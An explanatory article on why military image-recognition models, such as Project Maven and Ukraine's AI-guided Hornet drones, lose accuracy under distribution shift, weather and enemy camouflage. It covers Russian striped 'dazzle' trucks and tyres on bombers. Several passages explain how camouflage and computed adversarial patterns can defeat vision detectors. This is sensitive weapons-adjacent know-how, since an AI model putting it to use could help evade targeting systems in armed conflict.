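# How military AI models lose accuracy in wartime as the enemy adapts: evidence from Ukraine

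## How a recognition model learns and why its accuracy falls

A recognition model is software that learns from labelled examples to find and name objects in images, video or sound. Armed forces use recognition models to search drone footage for vehicles, detect the sound of approaching drones, and help attack drones find their targets. In Ukraine, they are in use at the front, mostly for basic recognition and tracking. Drones with AI are still a small share of the total. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, based the study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology.

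A model that works well when it first reaches the front tends to get worse. Its internal settings stay the same, but the scenes in front of the camera become less like the examples it was trained on. Engineers call this mismatch "distribution shift" and the resulting loss of accuracy "model decay". Decay can take years in peacetime, but in war an enemy speeds it up by painting, covering or replacing the things the model has to find.

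Few accuracy figures from the front are public. Outsiders rely on laboratory measurements, statements by companies and officials with a stake in how accurate the models appear, and inferences by experts who have never had access to the deployed software.

### From labelled pictures to a box, a name and a score

First, an annotator draws a box around every vehicle in a picture and labels it by type, such as truck, tank or howitzer. In sound recordings, the annotator marks the seconds in which a drone's engine is audible. Developers then run these examples through a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. The first outputs are close to random. A training program compares each output with the annotator's label, computes the error, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

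Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the algorithm learns to connect colours, patterns, textures and gradients with the labels in its training data. Programmers don't write rules for recognising features such as turrets or tracks.

For each object it finds, the finished model returns a box marking the object's position, a label, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer or operator sets a threshold, and the software shows only the detections that score above it. One popular family of detectors, YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), computes the boxes and label probabilities for a whole image in one pass through a single network. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes YOLO fast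 enough for live video. Automatic target recognition, which often runs on board the drone, detects and classifies an object, then tracks it from frame to frame.

MS COCO, a standard civilian training dataset, holds 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects. Military datasets are small and mostly secret. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets, partly because such models fit on cheap chips and partly because developers can retrain them quickly.

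Before release, developers test the model on a validation set, labelled data that they kept out of training. This set normally comes from the same cameras, places and months as the training data, so a high score shows only that the model performs well in conditions like those of the recent past. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2021) warned that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in a conflict as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be impossible to anticipate.

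### Why paint can matter to software

Training reinforces any feature that helps a network separate one label from another. If every Russian truck in the training pictures is forest green and carries a white "Z", then green paint and a "Z" reduce the error just as well as the shape of the cab does, and the network may come to depend on them. A soldier can paint over both in an afternoon. De Cubber discussed these cues in an interview with RFE/RL, but he was giving an expert's inference about what such software would learn and had not examined a Ukrainian model. In the same report, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave an example from Russian airfields. She said in 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble identifying a parked aircraft as a plane when there are tyres on its wings, but she gave no figure.

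Todd Humphreys's group at the University of Texas calls this weakness "brittleness". *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) explains that machine vision models often rely on very specific features, so an enemy can try to hide the expected features behind unexpected ones.

Researchers have argued for years about which features recognition models rely on, and the answer affects whether an army should use paint or netting. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Standard networks tended to follow the texture, while people followed the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, thought this test unfair because it shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, but little about which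 cue it needs on ordinary pictures. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept about 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away surface texture, and 92% when they removed colour. It kept only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of parts. Human volunteers kept 76% on the shuffled pictures, and better training alone raised the same network design to 62%.

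That seemed to favour shape, but shuffling a picture may do more damage than smoothing it. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated how much harder each alteration made it to tell categories apart, then compared alterations of equal strength. All five convolutional networks they tested (an older style of network) lost more from blurred texture than from warped shape. Whether networks rely more on shape or texture is still an open question.

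Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied much more on texture and colour than networks trained on everyday photographs. This would be a problem for drones, but it might not apply to recognising vehicles. The networks were trained to name types of land, such as fields and housing, which have few distinguishing features besides texture, whereas a truck seen from 100 metres also has an outline that a network could use.

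The most direct measurement on military vehicles comes from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch defence research organisation TNO. The researchers trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle, then tested it on camouflaged ones. They scored it by mean average precision, a mark out of 100 that drops when a detector misses a vehicle, names it wrongly or misplaces the box it draws around it. The score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. Branches and foliage lowered it to 54.1 and netting to 60.4. Multi-spectral camouflage, a covering meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, lowered it only to 75.4. This covering changes the vehicle's surface but leaves its outline mostly intact.

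So breaking up the outline seems to have reduced this detector's performance more than changing the surface did. The comparison is rough because only four of the seven vehicle types in the test had pictures with multi-spectral camouflage. The photographs were also taken from the ground at close range. The vehicles stayed plainly visible, and the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another. Recognizing vehicles from a drone high above a treeline is harder, so the TNO figures do not show how much accuracy a Ukrainian drone would lose.

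### Recall, precision and an invented example

Recall is the share of real targets that a model finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. A model that labels everything on the road a tank has perfect recall but very low precision.

In an invented example, a model finds 90% of military trucks in ordinary paint and 40% of repainted ones. When a fifth of the trucks are repainted, its overall recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. When three fifths are repainted, it is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%. Recall falls because more of the trucks are repainted, even though the model performs on each kind of truck exactly as it did before.

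In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military and 950 are civilian, and the model wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones as military.

| Invented case | Recall | False-alarm rate | True detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trucks in ordinary paint | 90% | 2% | 45 | 19 | about 70% |
| Three fifths repainted | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | about 61% |
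| Three fifths repainted, threshold lowered | 76% | 6% | 38 | 57 | 40% |

Precision drops in the second row even though the model flags no more civilian vehicles than before, because the 19 false detections are now a larger share of a smaller total. In the third row, the crew tries to recover the missing trucks by lowering the confidence threshold. The model finds eight of them but also flags 38 more civilian vehicles, which a human has to check and reject. Lowering the threshold is the only remedy available without new data, but it can create a lot of extra checking where most of the traffic is civilian.

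### Natural change, a new mix, and an enemy who watches

Machine learning specialists sort distribution shifts by what changes, and *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious software, gives the standard division. In covariate shift, the appearance of the inputs changes. In label shift, the proportions of the different labels change. In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes. For example, when an army starts to carry ammunition in civilian vans, the correct label for a picture of a van changes from "ignore" to "target". In war, it also helps to sort shifts by cause, because the cause determines what happens after the developers respond.

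**Natural change** means changes in season, terrain, weather and cameras, which can greatly reduce accuracy even when the enemy does nothing. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks to name the type of scene in aerial pictures, then tested them on a second collection gathered by other people in other places. The accuracy of the smallest network fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and that of the most robust one from 98.8% to 91.5%. Both drops were measured on scenes, not vehicles.

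A change of viewpoint also affects accuracy. Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors trained on civilian images on new footage of soldiers and vehicles, some from a French military site and some from snowy Norway. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles. The best reached an average precision of about 29 out of 100, and on small objects seen from the air none passed 10 on a stricter version of the score. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered it on ground-level images from 26.9 to 18.9. Some of the shortfall comes from the labelling, because the annotators' boxes included gun barrels, while a detector that had not been trained on tanks drew its box around the hull and scored lower as a result. Still, the study's conclusion that military models need military training data seems sound.

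**A new mix of targets** can lower accuracy even if each object looks the same as before. In the invented example, suppose the army withdraws most of its trucks, so that only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. Recall stays at 90%, so the model correctly detects nine of them, but it also flags about 20 of the 990 civilian vehicles, and precision falls from 70% to about 31%. Real mixes have changed as sharply. Russian forces at one stage parked their armoured vehicles to preserve them and sent infantry forward first, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). A model that is good at detecting tanks but poor at detecting small human figures would lose much of its overall recall after such a change, whether or not Russian commanders intended that effect.

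**Deliberate change** is the hardest of the three, because the enemy looks for the change that hurts the model most, while testing measures average performance. To extend the invented example, suppose the model has a recall of 90% on nine paint schemes and 40% on a tenth. If trucks appeared in these schemes at random, recall would average 85%, and a validation set with all ten in equal numbers would give the same figure. But an enemy who notices which trucks survive will use the tenth scheme on every truck, and recall will fall to 40%.

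Computer security has had this problem for decades. *Trident* (2026), another paper on malware detection, describes how malware writers often submit early versions to public detection tools, study the results and change the code until nothing flags it. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) calls network attack detection a worst case because the drift never ends, is partly caused by an adversary, and changes both the attacks and the ordinary traffic around them. On the battlefield, last year's snow pictures will help a recognition model when winter returns, but the enemy has no reason to go back to a paint scheme that has stopped working.

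The comparison with malware is imperfect because an enemy on the battlefield gets less feedback about what fools the model. A malware author can query a detector a thousand times in an evening, while a Russian transport unit sees only which of its trucks are hit. Drones also miss because of wind, jamming and tired pilots, so the unit learns slowly and may draw the wrong lesson. Capturing a drone should help, and Ukrainian firms encrypt the software on board partly for that reason, according to CSIS. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) shows what an opponent with free access to a detector could achieve in the laboratory. Camouflage designed against vehicle detectors kept working in new places, weather and seasons.

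An input unlike anything in the training data is "out of distribution", a term Humphreys used for the striped Russian trucks of 2026. A smaller change, such as a net over the engine deck, may be enough to push a score from just above the threshold to just below it.

### When the camera or the radio is at fault

Drones fail for many reasons unrelated to decay in a recognition model's accuracy. CEPA describes how Russian forces waited for the thick fog of the cold months to move vehicles again, because most Ukrainian drones relied on daylight cameras. A human analyst would find nothing in the fogged images either. Retraining a model also can't fix a jammed radio link. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its older X2 drone did badly in Ukraine in 2022 because it operated on fixed radio frequencies, which Russian forces could jam.

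If the drone's recording survives, a person can review it to tell these cases apart. If the person sees a truck that the model missed, the problem is in the model, and new training data might fix it. If the person can't see a truck either, the crew needs a different sensor, such as a thermal camera. If the recording shows a correct detection that never reached the operator, the link failed. Thin fog makes the picture unfamiliar but leaves it usable, so developers can train the model to handle it.

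This distinction is often lost in reports from the front, which usually give the share of drones that hit something. That share depends on jamming, weather, piloting and faulty warheads as well as recognition. CSIS rightly lists decoys and camouflage separately from electronic warfare and from poor visibility as obstacles to target recognition. The same study credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage, but also says that both confound it. Both statements can be true, because a model may cope well with the netting in its training data and badly with netting that appears a month later. The study adds that these models need continuous updates from the real world to stay accurate.

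### Confident and wrong

A model's confidence often doesn't fall when its input is unfamiliar. A detector is calibrated when its scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a paper on detectors that have to work outside their original setting, explains that calibration often fails under distribution shift. Wrong detections can get high scores and correct ones low scores, and the calibration error can differ between classes of object and between parts of the image.

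The reason is that, in a common design, the network divides a fixed total score of 1 among the labels it has. If those labels are "truck", "bus" and "car", the scores for a strange vehicle must still add up to 1 across those three, because the design has no option for "unlike anything in training". The score therefore measures how well one label fits compared with the others, not how familiar the picture is.

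Developers can adjust the confidence scores afterwards, but this is only a partial fix. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of road-scene detectors. In one, recalibration made the confidence scores on foggy streets more reliable, but the fog still degraded the detector's ability to locate objects. In the other, most of the detector's errors on unfamiliar road scenes were missed objects. Both studies set their thresholds on data that resembled the training data, as an army would also have to do before it meets the enemy's next change. Software can monitor for shift, but Almansour and Tonguz found its warnings weak when it judged one picture at a time.

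### Missed targets leave no record

To compute recall, someone must know how many real targets there were, including those the model missed. Testers can count the targets on a test range, but nobody knows the number on a road behind Russian lines. An operator looks at a false detection and rejects it, whereas a missed truck does not appear in any log.

In the invented example, a crew would notice little. The software flags 64 of the 1,000 vehicles before the repainting, and 49 after three fifths of the trucks have new paint. The model has lost a third of its recall, but the operator sees only 15 fewer alerts and a slightly higher proportion of wrong ones, as they would on a quiet day on the road.

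The gap persists through retraining if developers collect new pictures mainly from vehicles the model flagged, because they gather more of what it already recognises and few of the repainted trucks it missed. To find those trucks, a person has to watch footage that the software marked as empty, which is the work armies bought the software to avoid.

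## Project Maven and the war in Ukraine

The best-known accuracy figures for a military recognition model come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to find objects in drone footage. Most of what outsiders know about the project comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) and her earlier reporting for Bloomberg.

The name Project Maven refers both to a set of recognition models, built by several companies, and to Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts the models' detections on a map alongside radar, intercepted signals and other data. The platform can be useful even when the models are poor. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that about 20 people using it could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This finding is about how quickly the staff worked, so it is little evidence of whether the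 models can recognise a tank.

### Good in one country, poor in the next

Maven's models were tested in the Middle East in late 2017 on video from a small drone. Defense One (2017) reported that they correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and a handful of software updates. These figures presumably came from the programme itself.

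Special operators in Somalia, however, found the software useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. Both accounts may be right, since the scenes were different and it isn't clear whether the 80% measured precision, as Kraus's figure does.

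The Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review doesn't explain how success was measured, but the drop is a plausible case of distribution shift without any enemy adaptation.

### Retraining overnight for Ukraine

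When Russia invaded in February 2022, US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that had been testing Maven since 2020. Manson said in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, called Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms, and retrained the models overnight on the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv.

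Overnight was fast, given that training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At a hypothetical pace of one image per minute, 20 annotators would need more than eight hours to label them all, before any training began. The team may have had many annotators, or it may have adjusted existing models using far fewer images. The tanks were also convenient to train on because they stood in a column at a known location, and the Russians had not had time to work out how the software identified them.

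Combat soon produced images that the programme had not planned for, such as tanks with their turrets blown off. The models struggled with these, which matters because a destroyed tank is no longer a target. The programme also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The review gives no reason, but the cut suggests that much of what Maven had built for other places was of little use there.

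By May 2022 the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a phrase the Americans chose to avoid saying "targets". The points often came with an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus reports that the Americans sent 70 of them on some days, with a record of 267. Nobody has published how many were real military targets.

### 84%, 60% and 30%

Bloomberg published the accuracy figures in early 2024. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, using various types of imagery, correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's accuracy was about 60%, and only 30% in snow, according to the summary of Bloomberg's article in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024). The models have had well over two years to change since then, so these figures shouldn't be read as their current accuracy.

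Later accounts also describe the figures more vaguely. A newsletter summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, replaced "a tank" with "objects". In March 2026 Air Force Times attributed the figures to Pentagon data and gave the lowest as below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, without mentioning snow. The narrower wording is safer, because a score for tanks may not hold for trucks or howitzers.

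The figures appear to be measurements by the military, which most claims about these systems lack. But the published accounts omit how many pictures the test used, when and where it took place, how many pictures showed snow, and whether the soldiers and the software were given the same ones.

They also don't define "correctly identified". If it means recall, then out of 100 tanks the soldiers would find 84 and Maven 60, or 30 in snow. It could instead mean that someone had already located each vehicle and the model only had to name it. The score would then leave out any tanks the model would have missed, and its recall in real use would be lower.

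The most important missing number is the soldiers' own score in snow. If it stayed near 84%, the model was at fault, but if it also dropped to 40%, snow was hiding most of the tanks. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives reason to suspect the model, noting that Maven's training data was weighted towards deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere. Either way, the snow result shows that weather can reduce accuracy, but it is not evidence about Russian countermeasures.

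Precision was a problem too. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, 27 square kilometres would yield more false detections than the number of points the corps passed on during its record day. People had to weed these out, and they sometimes did so quickly. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

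The main reason to use a model that does worse than a soldier is speed. In one test on drone video, Maven took less than a second to detect a shepherd whom an analyst had needed 40 seconds to notice. A model that finds 60% of the tanks can still be valuable if it searches pictures that no human would have had time to open, and comparing it with soldiers is a poor measure of that value.

### An Air Force model that was sure of itself

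A smaller American trial shows why the operator may not notice such a drop. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The developers first fed the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that with the second sensor's data the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

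The size of the fall in accuracy is unknown, because Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original angle, where the program had performed well. The 90% was the program's own estimate of its success, so it can't be used as the earlier accuracy. The 25% comes from a real test, but it is an official's rounded recollection. The fall also can't be attributed to the viewing angle alone, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed at the same time.

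Simpson blamed the training data. The trial involved no enemy, and a change that a human analyst might have found trivial was enough to cause the errors. If most of the wrong answers had scores near 0.9, raising the confidence threshold to 0.8 would have removed few of them.

### A map that never reached the trenches

In April 2024 David Sanger reported in The New York Times that Maven had brought mixed results in Ukraine. A long extract from his book on the same subject appears in the Australian Financial Review's *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (2024). The problems described in the extract don't include any cases of the models misidentifying things.

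Part of the problem was getting information to soldiers at the front. American planners had hoped that soldiers in the trenches would receive the picture of the battlefield on phones or tablets, but field commanders said this never happened. Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, was often the only link between soldiers and their headquarters. Moore, the Central Command technology chief, had made a similar complaint about her own forces a year earlier. She said in a speech covered by Defense One (2023) that the network was the limiting factor for using anything at all at the front.

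Policy partly limited what Ukraine received. Its version of Maven did not rely on the most sensitive American intelligence or advanced systems, and President Biden had ruled that US forces must not directly target Russians. Sanger wrote that the Americans therefore did not give Ukraine precise targeting data. A later investigation by The New York Times (2025) contradicts this, finding that the partnership had "funneled precise targeting information down to Ukrainian soldiers in the field". Perhaps coordinates reached some units while the live map never reached the infantry's phones, but the two accounts still disagree about how precise the coordinates were. Kraus's description of the location data as "slightly imprecise" falls somewhere between them.

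Electronic warfare also caused some of the problems. Russian interference confused American-supplied drones and sometimes sent HIMARS rockets off course. Bad connections, legal limits and jamming would have caused problems even with a perfect recognition model.

The platform did give commanders valuable information. Early in the war, an American official with Maven on a tablet met a Ukrainian general at the Polish border who was certain that his forces had retaken a city. The American suggested that he phone a field commander, and the general learned that he was wrong. But the platform's information came from combining many sources, and there is no way to tell how much the recognition models contributed.

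### Tyres on the bombers

Russia may have put tyres on its bombers deliberately to counter software, whereas snow and missing turrets were accidents of the war. A satellite photograph from 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base, some 300 miles from Ukraine, with tyres laid over its wings and the top of its fuselage. Later images showed other types of aircraft covered in tyres.

Moore remarked a year later, at a public discussion on 13 September 2024, that this sort of thing defeats many computer vision models. She called it the "classic unclassified example" (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024), but in that passage she named neither Russia nor a particular model. She was well placed to know, but hers is an official's statement with no published test behind it. The effect is slightly surprising, since tyres on a wing leave most of the aircraft's outline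 visible from above. The finding that networks trained on aerial pictures rely heavily on texture and colour might explain it.

Moore did not confirm that Russia intended the effect, although The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took her remark as official confirmation of the purpose. Business Insider was more careful, noting that the purpose wasn't clear at first and that some observers thought the tyres were shields. Physical protection is a plausible explanation, since Ukrainian drones had attacked Engels many times by then.

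The case for deception is stronger, though it is circumstantial. Around the time the tyres appeared, Ukraine had begun using missiles with infrared cameras that compare the scene ahead with stored images of the target. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels. Paint can't stop shrapnel, so the silhouettes were clearly meant to fool a camera or someone looking at its pictures. Russia was probably trying to fool these missiles rather than recognition models, which learn to identify aircraft from thousands of labelled examples instead of matching a scene against a stored image. If so, the trouble for recognition models was a side effect. None of these accounts quotes a Russian order or officer, so Russia's intent remains uncertain.

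Moore worried about the delay. She argued that models that developers update twice a year are of little use if the enemy starts covering things with tarps and users cannot tell the modelling team. If the fix for tyres takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics change every week and the models must too. Moore wanted users to label new pictures and start retraining the models themselves, and her command was about to test tools for this from five suppliers.

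Her complaint seems at odds with the overnight retraining of 2022, but the difference is probably due to access to Maven's developers. The 18th Airborne Corps worked directly with them in a 90-day cycle of development and testing, and could ask for quicker changes between releases. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it, though she doesn't give an accuracy figure or say how long the improvement took. Users without direct contact with the developers would have to wait for the next update. Fast retraining during one emergency therefore doesn't show that a whole military can sustain that speed.

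### Wider use, but no newer score

Maven has spread widely since Bloomberg's article. NATO acquired its own version of Maven Smart System in spring 2025. By March 2026 every US combatant command had the platform, according to Manson, and American forces were using it in the war against Iran. That month the Pentagon made it an official programme of record and pushed for adoption across all services by September.

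No newer overall accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. Air Force Times relied on the 2024 numbers during the Iran war, and a guest on PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* also cited an investigation from two years earlier. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, but that number doesn't measure accuracy, because it doesn't show how many of the targets a model found or how many of its suggestions people rejected.

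A new figure may not appear soon. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, and the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing and evaluation of major weapons systems.

The available recent evidence is mostly descriptive. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Ukraine had tested Maven thoroughly and that it "still wasn't good enough", although officials could argue that the platform was really helpful. The programme has since collected a huge amount of imagery of Chinese ships. Video demonstrations, which don't measure how often the models succeed, showed them recognising Chinese destroyers, but ocean spray on a drone boat's lens could make them lose track of a vessel.

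On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Preliminary findings suggested that the target coordinates were based on old intelligence, which did not show that the building had become a school. If that is right, an outdated database entry caused the failure. People could easily mistake this for model decay, but retraining a recognition model wouldn't have corrected it.

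The closest thing to a current figure from the front concerns a different system. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in the March 2026 article that Air Force Times also carried that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". He gave no test results, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and so has little reason to understate how well the technology works.

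## Striped Russian trucks and paint aimed at software

In late May 2026, photographs began to circulate of Russian army trucks covered in black and white stripes. Ordinary camouflage is meant to hide a vehicle from both people and software, but the stripes make a truck easier for a person to see. Russian military bloggers said the stripes were meant to confuse the software on Ukrainian attack drones. This is probably the clearest public case from the war of paint aimed at a recognition model, but nobody appears to have published measurements of whether it worked.

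### Drones on the supply roads

Until early 2026, Russian supply trucks were fairly safe once they were well behind the front. Ukraine's small FPV drones, which pilots fly using the drone's camera, could reach about 30 km, and Ukraine used its missiles and long-range drones against refineries hundreds of kilometres away. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, told France 24 that Russia organised its supplies and prepared its assaults in the gap between these ranges, 30 to 120 km behind the front (*How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, 2026, reprinted by Modern Ghana). President Zelensky said in May that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 km between February and April. RFE/RL reported that the strikes reached up to 200 km.

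In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps explained the choice of targets. Near the front, supplies travel in a soldier's backpack, but further back they travel in cars, then trucks, then trains. A drone that flies deeper therefore destroys more cargo with each hit, and Russia has a much larger area to defend.

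The Hornet, a polystyrene drone with a two-metre wingspan that costs about $6,000, did much of this work. Its American maker, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Accounts of when it arrived differ by a year. RFE/RL says Ukraine has used it since spring 2026, and Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* (2026) also dates its combat debut to that spring. But *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) dates it to spring 2025, and the Azov officer said in June 2026 that his corps had been receiving Hornets for almost a year.

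These accounts most likely describe different versions. The basic Hornet reaches only 50 km, according to the officer. Azov's technicians extended the range and sent the modified drones into combat in January or February 2026. The public saw the results in spring. In *Ukraine's "Hornet" Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, Khomenko describes footage from 13 April of a Hornet with automated targeting hitting Russian trucks. In a video that Azov posted three days later, a red square marks a truck before the drone strikes it.

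By late May, an open-source project had counted more than 60 burnt trucks on two highways in three weeks, according to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026). The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that Ukrainian drones briefly blocked the R-280, the main road to Crimea, on 28 May.

### Stripes and swirls

The Ukrainian site Defense Express reported a striped KAMAZ truck on 30 May, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. A Russian blogger posted a photograph the next day and called the paint an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Two patterns had appeared by 1 June. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described broad, fairly straight stripes on KAMAZ trucks and a swirling, leaf-like design on a Ural.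 The paint covered even the wheels and tyres.

RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might show that the patterns were already evolving. That is possible, but the two designs came to light within days of each other, leaving very little time for Ukraine to retrain a model and for Russia to notice and respond. The designs in the photographs could also have come from two repair shops improvising separately.

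None of these accounts quotes a Russian order, so the paint's purpose has to be inferred from bloggers' posts and the paint itself. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare specialist at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting", in an article that Modern Ghana carried as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). The paint makes supply trucks more conspicuous, and it is hard to think of another reason to do that.

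Journalists quickly named the stripes "dazzle", after the patterns the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. A submarine crew had to aim a torpedo at where a ship would be minutes later, so they estimated its speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts. Dazzle paint was meant to spoil that estimate while the ship stayed in plain view. A Hornet needs such an estimate much less because it can correct its course all the way to the truck. Its software first has to recognise the truck, and the record of dazzle at sea is poor evidence of whether stripes can prevent that.

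### How the paint could lower recall

Stripes break up the large areas of dark green that a model may rely on, and they add sharp edges where the trucks in the training pictures had none. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), an early Russian report, also suggested that stripes of different widths would make it harder for software to work out a truck's size and shape.

De Cubber told RFE/RL that the patterns would "certainly have an effect" on the detector if they were missing from its training data. Humphreys thought the paint might work better than many people realised, because it makes the trucks look unlike the examples the software was trained on. Both men were reasoning from how such software usually behaves. Only people with access to the Hornet's training data know whether it included anything like the stripes. Perennial Autonomy declined to discuss the drone's piloting system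 with France 24.

Newdick argues that the paint is probably meant to work while the drone is still searching. This makes sense, since target lock can follow a truck the operator has selected without identifying it.

The software has many chances to recognise a truck during the search. According to Shumlianskyi, who drew on Russian examinations of wreckage, the Hornet cruises at 100 to 120 km/h and its cameras pick up targets at an average of 300 to 500 metres. The drone would therefore take between 9 and 18 seconds to reach a parked truck after picking it up. If the software processed ten frames a second, it would see the truck in at least 90 frames. If it recognised a striped truck in only 40% of frames, and its errors were independent from frame to frame, it would have a better than 99% chance of recognising the truck at least once in the first ten.

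The model's errors from frame to frame aren't independent, because the same paint is in every frame and may cause the same mistake each time. But as the drone approaches, the truck looks larger and the angle changes, so a pattern that prevents detection at 500 metres may fail at 200. The share of trucks the drone misses should therefore be smaller than the share of single pictures in which the model fails, unless the software needs many detections in a row before it alerts anyone.

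Laboratory work gives only a rough idea of how large the effect might be. In the Dutch TNO experiment, a covering that left most of a vehicle's outline intact impaired the detector much less than foliage did. Stripes also leave the outline intact, which suggests a modest effect. But networks trained on aerial pictures of land relied heavily on texture, and stripes change a truck's texture completely, so the effect could be larger.

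Researchers can fool a detector more effectively with patterns computed for that purpose. They run the detector on a camouflaged vehicle, adjust the pattern to lower the detector's score, and repeat. The 2026 image-editing experiments showed how durable such patterns can be. There is no sign that anyone designed the Russian stripes this way. To do so properly, Russia would need the Hornet's own model, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that the Hornet Russian forces captured and took apart lacked the software that makes it work. Russian volunteers wrote a 100-page report on the drone's components, including its Qualcomm processors, but nobody can tell from a list of parts which trucks the model would miss.

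Russia would therefore have to design its patterns against a substitute detector. A pattern made to fool one model often fools others, but usually less well, and the drop in effectiveness is hard to predict when the models were trained on different data. Anyone who paints a truck without using a detector at all is guessing which pattern will work.

### Zebras, chatbots and burnt trucks

Some of the strongest doubts came from Russian bloggers. The Telegram channel Two Majors joked that the stripes would help only if the KAMAZ truck were driving in a herd of zebras. Another channel, Military Informant, thought the paint was unlikely to affect current algorithms, but added that this could be confirmed only in combat.

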